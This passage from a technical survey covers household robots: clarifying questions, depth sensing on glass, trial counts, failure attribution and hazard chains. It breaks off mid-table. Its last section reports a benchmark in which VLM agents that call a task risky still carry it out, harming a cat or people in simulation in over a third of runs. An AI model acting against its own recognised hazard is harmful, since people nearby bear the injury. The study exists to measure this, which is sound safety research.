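which is 83% here. If the owner is asleep and a question costs 60 points, the limit drops to 38%. In the case of the two jugs, guessing would then cost less than asking, though leaving both jugs until morning may be better still. These costs suit mistakes that an owner can tolerate. For a possible scald, the separate limit on harm should apply first, whatever the totals say.

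Several recent systems use a version of this rule. *Value of Information* (2026) and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden of asking it. *MIGU* (2026) does the same for robot manipulation, but allows only one question. *ESearch-R1* (2025) trains an agent to combine sources of information that take little effort to use. In one run, the agent asked which of several screwdrivers the user wanted, recalled seeing that type on a workbench and went straight there. In another, it asked one question about several bottles and then set off too soon, without checking its memory.

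The models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't follow the rule when left to decide for themselves. The researchers set the penalty for a wrong repair at ten retries and for a question at three, which makes asking worthwhile if the robot's diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. They then varied the stated penalty for a question from one retry to ten. Three models asked every time, whatever the penalty, and none adjusted its behaviour as the penalties required. It seems better to let a program make the comparison, with p set to the accuracy that engineers have measured on similar scenes.

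The robot can also "look again" with another sensor. In the same study, classifiers using force data identified why an object had slipped from the gripper 99% of the time, compared with at most 55% for classifiers using camera images. Similarly, a robot could tell from the force on its wrist that a clear glass jug is full when it can't tell from the camera.

A question helps less if the robot misunderstands the reply. When the simulated person answered in everyday language instead of repeating the listed options, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while that of two others stayed about the same. For the two jugs, the robot could point to each in turn and ask for a yes or no, so that the answer directly identifies the jug the instruction refers to.

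## Testing with transparent, reflective and cluttered scenes

A depth sensor that measures the counter and the toaster to within a few millimetres may return nothing for the glass jug between them. Kitchens are full of glass and polished metal, so a test with only matte, opaque objects will overstate how well a household robot works.

### Why depth sensors fail on glass and metal

Depth sensors work best on surfaces such as paper or matt paint, which scatter light in all directions. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HDCNet*, explain what goes wrong on other materials. Glass lets light through and bends it, so little returns from the front surface. Shiny metal reflects light in one direction, usually away from the sensor. The effect depends on how the sensor measures distance:

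- A stereo camera finds the same spot in two images and calculates the distance from the shift between them. On glass, most of the visible pattern belongs to whatever is behind it.
- A structured-light sensor projects a pattern and measures how surfaces displace it. The pattern can pass through the jug and land on the wall.
- A time-of-flight sensor times how long light takes to return. Light that reaches the wall returns later, so the reported distance is too long.

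The sensor therefore returns either a hole, meaning no value at all, or a wrong distance. For a stereo camera,

distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift

Suppose the robot's camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and two lenses 5 centimetres apart, and the jug is 0.90 metres away (all figures are invented). The jug's surface should shift by 600 × 0.05 / 0.90 = 33 pixels between the two images. If the camera instead matches the tiles on the wall 1.20 metres away, it measures a shift of 25 pixels and reports a distance of 1.20 metres. For the pixel in the first worked example, this puts the jug's surface 31 centimetres from its true position.

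A precise depth camera can still return no reading for many pixels. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) fitted a model to measurements from two real cameras. For the wrist camera at a typical working distance, the model predicts an error of 0.19 millimetres but no reading for 16.4% of pixels. For the fixed camera, it predicts a larger error of 2.86 millimetres but no reading for just 2.1% of pixels.

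Switching to another type of sensor may not help. In Tan, Sun and colleagues' *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), both a structured-light camera and a stereo camera left large holes in their depth maps around glass walls and mirrors. *PRISM* (2026) describes a microwave door whose semi-transparent window bends light and produces ghost surfaces.

### From a missing surface to a wrong plan

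If the sensor returns no depth readings where the jug stands, a map builder such as ConceptGraphs may have too few points to create an object for it. The planner then receives an object list without the jug, and may route the arm through the jug or put the toaster on top of it.

A wrong distance can be worse than a missing one. Many mapping programs treat the space between the camera and the measured surface as empty, because light apparently passed through it. If the camera measures the distance to the wall behind the jug, the program marks the jug's position as free. With no reading, the program can mark the space as unknown and keep the arm out.

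The program can use the colour image for a simple check on the depth reading. If the region labelled "jug" has the same depth as the wall around it, the program should reject the reading, because a real jug would be closer to the camera than the wall behind it.

Objects with both transparent and opaque parts cause a different error. *DCIRNet* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the grasp detector tends to consider only the opaque part and propose a grasp that collides with the transparent part. Given a clear jug with an opaque plastic lid, for example, the robot might plan a grasp for the lid as if it were floating above the counter.

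Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, measured the effect on whole tasks. Their system uses a VLM to write a plan, checks and completes the steps, and carries them out with one arm. A neural network reconstructs the depth from a stereo camera's two images. The researchers compared this with the camera's own depth, in ten trials per task:

| Task | Reconstructed depth | Camera's own depth |
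|---|---|---|
| Take a clear object from a tight shelf | 100% | 60% |
| Pour liquid of a requested colour into a container | 80% | 30% |
| Line up objects on a shelf | 70% | 20% |

The planning method was the same in both columns, so better depth probably explains most of the difference. The system used depth to locate objects and to build its collision map. In the last task, poor depth kept the robot from packing the objects closely enough to fit on the shelf.

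### What clutter adds

Clutter causes errors even when every object is opaque. If a toaster hides the lower half of a jug, the robot may estimate the jug's centre too high. If two objects touch, the system may outline them as one. Errors about which object is resting on which are more dangerous. For example, if a bowl stands on a plate and only the plate's rim is visible, the map may record both as "on counter". The planner may then have the robot pick up the plate first, tipping the bowl onto the floor.

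The robot's own arm can also block the view, as it does in a PRISM task when the robot puts an object in a drawer.

Cluttered scenes are harder for a robot to perceive when they contain glass. When a clear jug stands in front of a clear vase, one pixel shows several surfaces, but an ordinary depth map stores only one distance per pixel. *UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists stacked clear objects as an unsolved problem for its method.

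Clutter can also mislead a VLA. *InstructVLA* (2025) shows a failure in which a pear and a lemon both influenced the model's movement, and the gripper went between them and hit the table. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* by having a VLM select the relevant objects and masking out the rest before the image reaches the VLA. They report large gains over ordinary VLAs in tests with distractors, absent targets, new backgrounds and unfamiliar objects. However, masking may also hide a wine glass that the arm needs to avoid, so a separate collision check should use the full scene.

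### Filling in the missing depth

Depth completion uses a neural network to repair a faulty depth map. The network takes the colour image and the depth map and estimates a distance for every pixel. Tan and colleagues trained one such network, LingBot-Depth, by hiding 60% to 90% of the depth patches in each training image and having it predict the missing distances from the colour image and the remaining depth. They were more likely to hide patches where the sensor had already failed, because these tend to cover the difficult surfaces.

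The researchers then tried 20 grasps per object with a robot hand:

| Object | Successes with raw depth | Successes with refined depth |
|---|---|---|
| Steel cup | 13 | 17 |
| Clear cup | 12 | 16 |
| Toy car | 9 | 16 |
| Clear storage box | Not graspable | 10 |

The method's refined depth made the storage box graspable, but half the attempts still failed.

Three other systems show similar gains. The first two tests used five attempts per object. Cao and colleagues used 20 cluttered scenes, each with five objects, many of them clear or shiny.

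| System | Test | Raw depth | Completed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCNet | 9 objects, two-finger gripper | 15.6% | 75.6% |
| DCIRNet | 10 objects, multi-finger hand | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| UA-Depth | 20 cluttered scenes, two-finger gripper | 54.4% | 76.7% |

The rows don't show which network is best, because the objects, grippers and grasp planners differ. (The HDCNet paper's results table also calls the network "HTMNet", presumably another name for it.)

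The evidence is stronger for transparent objects than for reflective ones. In the HDCNet test, success with the seven bottles rose from 3 of 35 attempts to 28 of 35, but success with a reflective box stayed at 1 of 5. In the DCIRNet test, success with a metal part stayed at 3 of 5.

Cao and colleagues allowed the robot up to three failed attempts per object. With raw depth, it eventually cleared 88% of the objects, even though almost half of its attempts failed. Each failed attempt could break a glass jug, so the success rate per attempt is more useful than the share of objects cleared.

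### A plausible surface in the wrong place

A hole in the depth map shows that the measurement failed, but a completed map has a smooth surface everywhere, including where the network's estimate is wrong. *MIR-Depth* (2026) reports such errors in several earlier methods. Two spread background readings across the hollow inside of clear containers, and a third blurred the objects into the table. The resulting grasp plans drove the gripper into the tabletop or missed the container's opening. A fourth method merged neighbouring clear objects.

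Training data may be part of the problem. For LingBot-Depth's two million real images, the "true" depth came from another neural network that compared left and right infrared images. The researchers discarded pixels where the two views disagreed. Many of those pixels probably showed glass, so the real images may offer the least guidance on glass, where the network most needs it. Simulated images with exact depth fill some of that gap.

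UA-Depth estimates the uncertainty of its depth values at every pixel to show which ones are guesses. Using that estimate to choose grasps raised the average score on a benchmark from 23.1 to 24.0, but success on the real robot fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The drop could be due to chance, but the researchers show one way it can happen. The robot chose a spot near the edge of an object, where the depth was reliable but the grip was unstable.

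Keeping the original record of holes alongside the completed map is safer. The robot can then use the completed surface to plan a grasp, while the collision checker treats filled-in areas as uncertain and leaves a wider margin around them.

The rest of the system may also need retraining. Cao and colleagues tested a program that estimates objects' position and orientation. When they trained it on raw depth and then gave it completed depth, its score on a strict overlap test fell from 17.2% to 11.4%. Training it on completed depth raised the score to 30.3%.

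### What VLAs gain and lose with colour images alone

A VLA that uses only colour images never receives a false distance from a depth sensor, but it has to judge distance from appearance, which is difficult with a single camera. The InstructVLA paper attributes one of the model's failures to its having only a fixed external camera view, from which it could not tell where the gripper was relative to the object.

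Guo, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping*, measured the trade-off with a conventional grasping system. With a depth camera, their robot could grasp all the opaque objects and none of the transparent ones. With depth estimated from one colour image, a two-finger gripper succeeded in 82% of 50 trials with opaque objects and 70% of 50 with transparent ones. Using colour alone thus let the robot grasp transparent objects but made it less reliable with opaque ones. The method also needs a fixed camera and a one-time calibration with known distances.

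Transparent objects remain harder to grasp even when a system uses several colour images. *MG-Grasp* (2026), which combines four views, succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with everyday objects but only 11 of 20 with transparent ones.

Rasool and colleagues tested what depth adds to a learned policy by training small imitation policies in simulation, with and without depth, to pick up a cube. Depth without holes (missing pixels) raised success by about 10 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when the noise was 20 times the real camera's. Holes covering about a sixth of the wrist image removed the gain. The policies had learned to ignore depth when a second input, the validity mask, marked some pixels as missing. Filling the holes and marking every pixel as valid restored most of the benefit.

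Policies trained on perfect depth data and then run with a real sensor could do worse than policies that used no depth data. When the depth data had holes only after training, two of the three policy types scored 14 and 27 points below their colour-only versions.

The study did not test VLAs, so these results may not carry over to them. It also placed holes in the depth images at random, whereas a glass jug would cause holes over the object the robot needs to grasp. Filling those holes could create a false surface where the robot's fingers close. For now, a colour-only VLA seems a reasonable choice when the depth images have many holes, as long as a separate system checks for collisions.

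### A test protocol for the jug

The best comparison uses two identical glass jugs, one of them coated in matt paint. Because the shape and size are the same, any difference in perception comes mainly from the material. Guo and colleagues used a similar method to obtain the true depth of clear objects, replacing each with an opaque one of the same shape in the same position. *TransGraspNet* (2026) coats laboratory glassware to make it opaque. The tester can mark the clear jug's place on the counter, measure the coated copy there and compare the two readings. A shiny steel jug with a matt copy would test reflections in the same way.

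The tester then varies the scene:

- **Clutter** has four levels: the jug alone, other objects nearby, objects touching it, and half of it hidden. To measure how much is hidden, the tester counts the jug's visible pixels and divides by the count when it stands alone.
- **Background and lighting** have three settings: a plain wall in soft light, patterned tiles in soft light, and a plain wall in direct sunlight. The tiles show whether the camera is measuring the wall through the glass, and the sunlight produces bright reflections.

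This gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations. Both jugs should appear in the same arrangements, with other objects in the same places. Some extra trials should include the vase but no jug, to measure false alarms.

A single success rate would hide where the glass causes trouble, so each trial needs four scores. In this invented example, each jug has 84 trials, and each row counts only those that also passed the rows above it:

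| Score | Passes if | Matt jug | Glass jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The robot finds and outlines the jug | 82 | 78 |
| Position | The stored centre is within 1 centimetre of the true one | 79 | 49 |
| Plan | The steps suit the real scene, whatever the map shows | 77 | 47 |
| Grasp | The jug leaves the counter and stays in the gripper | 71 | 38 |

The robot detects both jugs almost equally well but often misjudges the position of the glass one, so a better object detector would help little. The 1-centimetre limit suits a gripper that opens 2 centimetres wider than the jug's neck, and a different gripper would need a different limit. Some of the gap in the last row could come from the paint, which may be easier to grip than glass.

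For a robot that uses a learned policy, Rasool and colleagues also suggest a test that replaces the depth image with one from a different scene. If the robot's success rate doesn't change, the policy isn't using depth, and a better depth camera is unlikely to help.

### How many trials are enough

Ten successes in 20 attempts, the result for LingBot-Depth's storage box, look like a 50% success rate. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for success rates, gives this range. For k successes in n trials, the 95% interval is

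(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

With k = 10 and n = 20, this is 0.50 ± 0.20. More trials narrow the range slowly:

| Trials, half of them successful | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

Estimating the difference between two success rates is harder than estimating one. With the clear cup, refined depth raised success from 12 of 20 to 16 of 20, but by a related calculation the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 44. The combined results for the two cups and the toy car are stronger evidence for LingBot-Depth, with successes rising from 34 of 60 to 49 of 60.

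A tester needs about 82 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 80%. Running each of the 24 combinations seven times gives 168 trials, or 84 per jug. At three minutes per trial (an invented figure), this takes about eight and a half hours. These trials are enough to compare the two jugs overall, but only 21 use the glass jug at each clutter level, so those results would be nearly as uncertain as the storage box's.

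These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Five attempts at the same bottle in nearly the same position are closer to one trial than to five independent ones, so the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated value. Moving the object and rearranging the clutter between attempts makes them more independent. Cao and colleagues calculated their intervals from whole scenes instead of individual grasps, which accounts for the tendency of attempts in the same scene to succeed or fail together.

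## Deciding whether perception or planning caused a failure

Suppose the household robot fails half of its test runs and its developers have time to improve one component. They need to know whether better perception or better planning would prevent more failures. They can label each failure with the earliest step that made success impossible, replace one component's output with the correct output and run the task again, or have a model diagnose the recordings. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same robot.

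### Labelling the earliest error that the robot never repaired

The last error is often a symptom of an earlier one. If the robot misses the jug and then opens an empty gripper in the cupboard, the placing step fails because the robot never grasped the jug.

In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a rule for identifying the cause of a failed run. They ran a robot agent five times on each of 20 simulated household tasks, and 81 of the 100 runs failed. For each failed run, they set aside any error the robot repaired within its next three replanning attempts, then counted the earliest remaining error that prevented completion as the cause. By this rule, 21.0% of failures came from task planning, 25.9% from navigating to a suitable position and 53.1% from manipulation.

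None of these categories is perception, so choosing the wrong target counts as planning, and misjudging the target's position can count as manipulation. The split shows where the robot failed, but developers can't tell from it whether to replace the detector or the planner.

The labels seem fairly consistent. Three separate runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed a cause for each failure, and people checked the proposals. On a random sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on 26. If the reviewers had seen the proposals first, that may explain some of their agreement.

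In a simulator, a program can apply such rules without human labels. *GG-Nav* (2026) does this for robots searching for an object, and assigns each failure to the first rule that fits:

1. **Exploration:** the target never entered the camera's view.
2. **Grounding:** the target was in view, but the model never matched it to the right object.
3. **Tracking:** the model matched it once, then lost it or gave its identity to something else.
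4. **Reaching:** the model kept the right match, but the robot ended at least 1 metre away.
5. **Stopping:** the robot came within 1 metre but not within the required 25 centimetres.

The robot failed at exploration if the jug was hidden behind the toaster for the whole run, and at grounding if the jug was in view but the robot only ever matched "jug" to the vase.

One label per run can be too few. A robot told to "clear the counter" might leave the jug because it never saw it and also drop a bowl. *RoboQuest* (2026) therefore labels each unmet requirement separately. It also checks whether the images the model received contained the deciding evidence. If they did and the model overlooked an error, the label is "wrong decision". If they didn't, the label is "missing evidence". A "wrong decision" can still be a perception error, for example if the image showed water in the jug but the model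 didn't recognise it.

*VLAN* (2026), a test of navigation models, sorts runs by whether the model named the right obstacle and whether its predicted movement succeeded. A table caption describes a correct name followed by a failed movement as a pure planning failure. The paper's text rightly makes a weaker claim, because a model can name an obstacle correctly and still misjudge where it is. The robot in the invented glass jug test had the same problem.

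### What the robot has to record

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every image and depth map that the models received, with times | Whether the jug was visible |
| The object list or scene graph at each decision | Whether the stored facts were already wrong |
| The binding for each name in the plan | Which object "jug_1" meant |
| The full prompt, the plan and the results of any checks | Whether the plan followed from the stored facts |
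| Joint positions, gripper width, forces and commands | Whether the hand missed or the jug slipped |
| True positions and states, from an independent source | Whether the stored facts matched the kitchen |
| Software versions, settings and random seeds | Whether engineers can repeat the run |

*RoboQuest* saves the simulator's state 20 times a second, along with the three camera views the model received at each decision. Replaying those states shows which object each pixel belonged to. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar records for simulation platforms, including object positions, scene settings and logs.

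On a real robot, the true positions and states are the hardest to get. A fixed second camera can supply some of them, and a person can measure the rest.

A program can check each plan twice, once against the stored facts and once against the true ones. A plan that fails to reach the goal even from the stored facts contains a planning error. If the plan works from the stored facts but not from the true ones, the fault is in perception or a stale world state. If it passes both checks and the robot still fails, the likely cause is control, unless the plan is missing a precondition. For example, a plan to tilt a jug of hot water passes both checks if no step has a precondition about the jug's contents. An engineer therefore still has to review failures where the plan passed both checks.

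### Replacing one component's output with the truth

Oracle substitution means replacing one component's output with the correct answer to measure how much that component's errors reduce performance. LookPlanGraph did this by supplying correct scene updates from the simulator.

To compare two components, the tester needs all four combinations. These success rates are invented:

| | Robot's own plan | Perfect plan |
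|---|---|---|
| **Robot's own perception** | 50% | 65% |
| **Perfect perception** | 75% | 95% |

Perfect perception adds 25 points if it comes first (50% to 75%) and 30 if the plan is already perfect (65% to 95%). A perfect plan adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives

- perception: (25 + 30) / 2 = 27.5 points
- planning: (15 + 20) / 2 = 17.5 points
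- everything else, such as a slipping grasp: 100 − 95 = 5 points

which add up to the 50 points of failure. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value.

The order of the repairs matters because some runs contain both kinds of error. The simplest explanation of these numbers is that, out of 100 runs, 25 fail only because of perception, 15 only because of planning, and 5 because of both. Those five succeed only after the second repair, so they are counted toward whichever repair comes second. Labelling each failure by its earliest error would usually assign all five to perception, because perception runs before planning. That would give 30 failures for perception and 15 for planning, the same split as repairing planning first.

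For developers who can improve only one component, the gains from a single repair (25 and 15) are more useful than the averages. A real upgrade will probably gain less because it will be imperfect.

The comparison needs many runs. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 10-point difference between the two repairs has a 95% interval of about −3 to 23 points, so repairing planning could still be the better choice. With 400 runs per cell, the interval shrinks to about 4 to 16 points. Using the same starting scenes in every cell usually narrows it further. The number of cells doubles with each component, so four components require 16 cells.

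It is easy to repair more than one component by accident. A person who writes the "perfect plan" while looking at the kitchen may include a jug that the robot's list omits, which repairs perception too, so they should see only the robot's list. Likewise, when developers supply "perfect perception", they should not add the water's temperature if the list normally has no field for it, unless they want to test that addition.

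In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this approach for three systems that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. They built separate oracles for perception, memory, planning and the choice of action. They distinguish an error, where a component's output differs from the expected one, from a task failure, because many errors do not make the task fail. Repairing failed runs with the oracles succeeded in 81.30% to 96.69% of cases.

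That is good evidence that the oracles usually found something that mattered, but their answers are not always correct. Another image model supplies the expected perception, and it could mislabel the same vase as a jug. The planning oracle compares the robot's route with a near-optimal one, so it can count a different route that also works as an error.

Oracle substitution is harder with a VLA, which may have no object list to replace. The tester can change the scene instead, for example by swapping the glass jug for its matt copy.

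### What still fails when planning follows formal rules

The planner in the August 2026 study by Albinhassan and colleagues blocks any action with unmet preconditions. The system also gathers facts separately from planning, which makes its failures unusually easy to locate.

In the fact-gathering phase, a VLM uses camera images to choose where to go, what to open and when to look again. It can propose that the jug is on the counter, but the system stores an object's location as a fact only after it has located the object from several viewpoints or successfully interacted with it, for instance by picking it up and putting it back. Until then, the proposal can only trigger another look.

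The planning phase receives the resulting facts but no images. A language model proposes actions that the formal rules permit, and a tree search compares sequences of these actions by their estimated distance from the goal. The robot then carries out the whole plan without looking again.

The researchers tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, another household simulator. For comparison, the same models chose one action at a time directly from the images.

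| Model | VirtualHome, two phases | VirtualHome, direct | ALFWorld, two phases | ALFWorld, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 10.0% | 97.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 62.5% | 95.5% | 26.9% |

Averaged over the three models, the two-phase system failed to acquire a correct state in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. In another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, it had a usable state but missed the goal. By these percentages, about 32 of its 36 failures were failures to acquire the state. Some of these involved small objects that blended into the background, such as a fork on a tabletop. In others, the robot ran out of steps before it found the object, which is more a search failure than a recognition failure.

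The finding that perception caused nearly 90% of failures may not hold for robots in general, because planning had few ways to fail in these benchmarks. The goal was supplied in symbols, so the system could not misunderstand an instruction, and the planner's rules closely matched how the simulators behave. In a real kitchen, a missing precondition or a slipping grasp would add failures that this test excludes.

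The same model also fails differently in another system. When Qwen3.5-27B acted directly in ALFWorld, 14.9% of tasks ended in grounding failures and 58.2% failed to reach the goal for other reasons. Those labels describe how a run ended, so an earlier perception error could have caused either kind of failure.

The study also contains a real example of the order problem, between two parts of the planner. The results are for the 27B model:

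| Planner | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Formal rules only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In ALFWorld, the rules add 17 points on their own and 66 when added after search. In VirtualHome, they add 37.5 points on their own and none after search. An engineer who tested only one order could conclude that the rules were essential or useless, depending on which order it was.

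### Why published failure shares disagree

In *EmbodiedBrain* (November 2026), Du, Zhang and colleagues examined 160 failures of an agent that navigates with a map and a memory it manages itself. They attributed 38.8% to target grounding errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and 35.6% to navigation or planning errors. The rest were errors in spatial reasoning, in carrying out the final action, or in the test environment.

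The causes of failure varied widely by task. Grounding errors made up 65.0% of failures in searching for an object, while planning errors made up 62.5% of failures in following a route. In tasks that involved interacting with objects or people, 32.5% of failures came at the final action, after the agent had identified the right target. The sample included 40 failures from each of four groups of tasks, regardless of how common failures were in each group, so the overall 38.8% depends on this equal sampling. With only 40 cases, the true share behind the 65.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

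*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) analysed plans that models had written but no robot had carried out. It attributed 45% of failures to execution, 25% to common sense, 24% to identification and 6% to the required format. "Execution" here means that the written plan left out a step, added a needless one, or used a wrong or undefined action, which most engineers would call planning errors. Common-sense errors included folding several pieces of clothing at once. The "format" category is also mixed, since it includes giving a task to the wrong arm of a two-armed robot.

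One invented failure shows how much the categories matter. The jug and the vase are both in view, the VLM takes the vase for the jug, and the planner sends the arm to the vase. By their definitions, the studies would probably label it as follows:

| Study | Label |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Task planning |
| Du and colleagues | Target grounding |
| Luo and colleagues | Identification |
| *RoboQuest* | Wrong decision |
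| Albinhassan and colleagues | Exploration or representation |

The studies also differ in their tasks and in who or what assigns the labels. SayCan's 65 to 35 split compares language errors with affordance errors, and OntoPlan's 13 wrong-object failures happened with a correct map and no camera. Both results are relevant to grounding, but neither isolates perception.

A share of failures also doesn't show how often the robot fails. State acquisition errors account for a far larger share of failures in the two-phase system than grounding errors do in EmbodiedBrain, yet they caused fewer than 5% of tasks to fail on either benchmark. Fixing the planner raises perception's share of failures even if perception stays the same. Developers comparing two versions of a robot should therefore count failures of each kind per 100 tasks.

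### How far to trust an automatic diagnosis

Reviewing recordings by hand is slow, and *RoboBench* includes a multiple-choice test of how well models can do it instead. The highest score for identifying the cause of planning errors was 80.74%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For execution errors, which in this part of the benchmark means physical mistakes such as a misplaced gripper, the highest score was only 43.71%, from RoboBrain 2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.17%. People scored about as well as the best model on each kind, with 80.67% on planning errors and 47.30% on execution errors.

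The researchers created the planning errors by altering correct plans, whereas the execution errors came from real robots, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if people trained in robotics identify fewer than half of the physical causes, the images probably don't contain enough information. Force and joint records may help more than a better model would.

In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to diagnose six kinds of failure: a skipped step, the wrong object, a wrong position, a wrong orientation, a poor grasp and bad timing. Most training examples came from simulated runs in which the researchers had inserted one of these errors. On the project's own test, which also includes questions about the task and how to correct the failure, the model averaged 79.10 out of 100, compared with 57.42 for GPT-4o. On real-world video, its lead fell to about 3 points (68.94 against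 65.89).

It did much worse on other researchers' data. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, tested several models on a simpler question, whether a plan was correct or an action had succeeded. They trained their own model, Guardian, on about 36,000 examples from simulated and real robots. The table shows accuracy on three sets of recordings that Guardian had not seen in training:

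| Model | RoboFail, actions | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, actions | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC-7B | 25% | 5% | 54% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 67% | 77% | 85% | 79% |
| Guardian | 86% | 70% | 77% | 89% | 85% |

UR5-Fail contains equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score about 50%, and RoboFAC's 2% is too low to be explained by ignorance alone. RoboFAC was trained to answer questions about videos, and it may have given answers that could not be scored as yes or no. The comparison is therefore a little unfair, but it shows how badly a specialised diagnostic model can transfer.

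Guardian is accurate enough to be useful for sorting recordings, but its scores don't show that it can identify causes. A model can correctly report that the robot failed to lift the jug without determining whether the detector or the gripper caused the failure.

A higher success rate after a diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. On a real arm, RoboFAC's advice raised success from 30% without correction to 61.25% after up to five attempts. Five attempts without advice reached 47.5%, so retrying alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

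A model that checks a robot's plans and actions can also cause failures by giving bad advice. Pacaud and colleagues ran 60 real-robot trials of each setup. In normal conditions, the robot succeeded 34 times without a checker, 28 times with a general model that had no training on robot failures, and 44 times with the checker Guardian. But when people moved or swapped objects during the task, even the general model raised successes from 9 to 25.

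Errors in diagnosis also distort the totals. In a made-up example, suppose that perception causes 60% of failures and planning causes 40%, and that the diagnostic model mislabels 20% of each kind as the other. It will then attribute 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of failures to perception. If it mislabels 40% of each kind, that share falls to 52%, and the two components will look almost equally at fault.

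Engineers can correct for this if they label a random sample of failures by hand to measure the error rate, e:

true share = (reported share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a reported share of 56% and an error rate of 20%, the formula recovers the true share of 60%. It assumes that the diagnostic model blames planning for perception errors at the same rate as it blames perception for planning errors. If the rates differ, the engineers need to measure them separately. They also need to repeat the check after each major change to the robot, because the model may handle the new failures badly.

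## Tracing how a grounding error leads to physical harm

A robot whose object list shows a jug of hot water as empty has not hurt anyone yet, because several more things have to go wrong first. ISO 12100, a general standard for machine safety, describes the later part of the chain, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, summarise. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation exposes a person to it, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. A grounding error adds the first two steps:

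1. A stored fact or binding does not match the scene.
2. The planner issues a command that looks reasonable given that fact.
3. The arm moves, or releases energy such as heat.
4. A person, animal or fragile object is in the way.
5. No barrier stops the movement in time.

In the jug scene, each kind of grounding error can lead to a different harm (all four cases are invented):

| Error | Wrong belief | Command | Harm | Possible barrier |
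|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated object | The jug is in its usual place, though it broke last week | Reach for it | The arm hits the hand of someone wiping the counter | A limit on contact force |
| Wrong object | A jug of clear descaler is the water jug | Hand it to a guest who asks for water | The guest drinks descaler | Asking the owner which jug to use |
| Affordance | The jug is empty, though it is full of hot water | Tilt it to fit the shelf | The water scalds someone | Weighing the jug before tilting it |
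| Stale world state | The shelf is clear, though someone has since put wine glasses there | Slide the jug in | Broken glass | A new look at the shelf |

A precondition check would pass all four commands.

### Why most errors end harmlessly

Harm requires every step in the chain, so its probability is a product in which each term assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm) = P(wrong belief) × P(dangerous energy) × P(someone exposed) × P(no barrier works)

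Suppose the list wrongly shows the jug as empty in 2% of tasks, the water is hot enough to scald in 25% of those, someone is standing close by in 20% of the remaining cases, and the barriers fail half the time. With these invented numbers, the robot scalds someone in 1 of every 2,000 tasks, or about once every five and a half years if it moves the jug once a day.

That estimate is too low if the 20% chance that someone is nearby is an overall average, because one event can cause several of the steps. For example, someone making tea might fill the jug after the robot last looked, heat the water and stay by the counter. If someone is nearby in 80% of the cases with hot water, the rate rises to 1 in 500, or about once every 16 months.

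Many errors also end at step 3 because the robot fails. If the jug doesn't exist, the gripper usually closes on air. The planner in HEAL that turned on a shower instead of a washing machine would mostly waste water. The more dangerous errors are those where the robot completes every step, such as when the arm smoothly tilts a full jug. They matter most when the object is hot, sharp, heavy or toxic, when someone is close, and when the robot cannot undo the action.

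### Agents that recognise a hazard and act anyway

An agent that has the facts right can still cause harm if it doesn't consider what its action will do. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 hazardous and 12 safe tabletop scenes in a simulator. In one hazardous scene, the agent is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the door's path. The hazardous tasks can't be completed safely, so the agent should refuse them.

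Twelve VLM agents controlled a robot arm by choosing from a small set of movements or refusing. Their instructions did not mention safety. Each agent ran every hazardous scene with three rewordings of the instruction, and a program checked the simulator's state for harm. The agents refused in 27.3% of the runs, failed in 35.3% and caused harm in 37.4%.

The researchers also asked each model whether carrying out the same instructions would be risky. Ten of the twelve answered yes more than 87% of the time, but only two refused in more than 70% of runs when they controlled the arm. The table shows five of the agents. The "other scenes" column is calculated from the study's results by category.

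| Model | Called it risky when asked | Refused | Caused harm | Harm in poisoning scenes | Harm in other scenes | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
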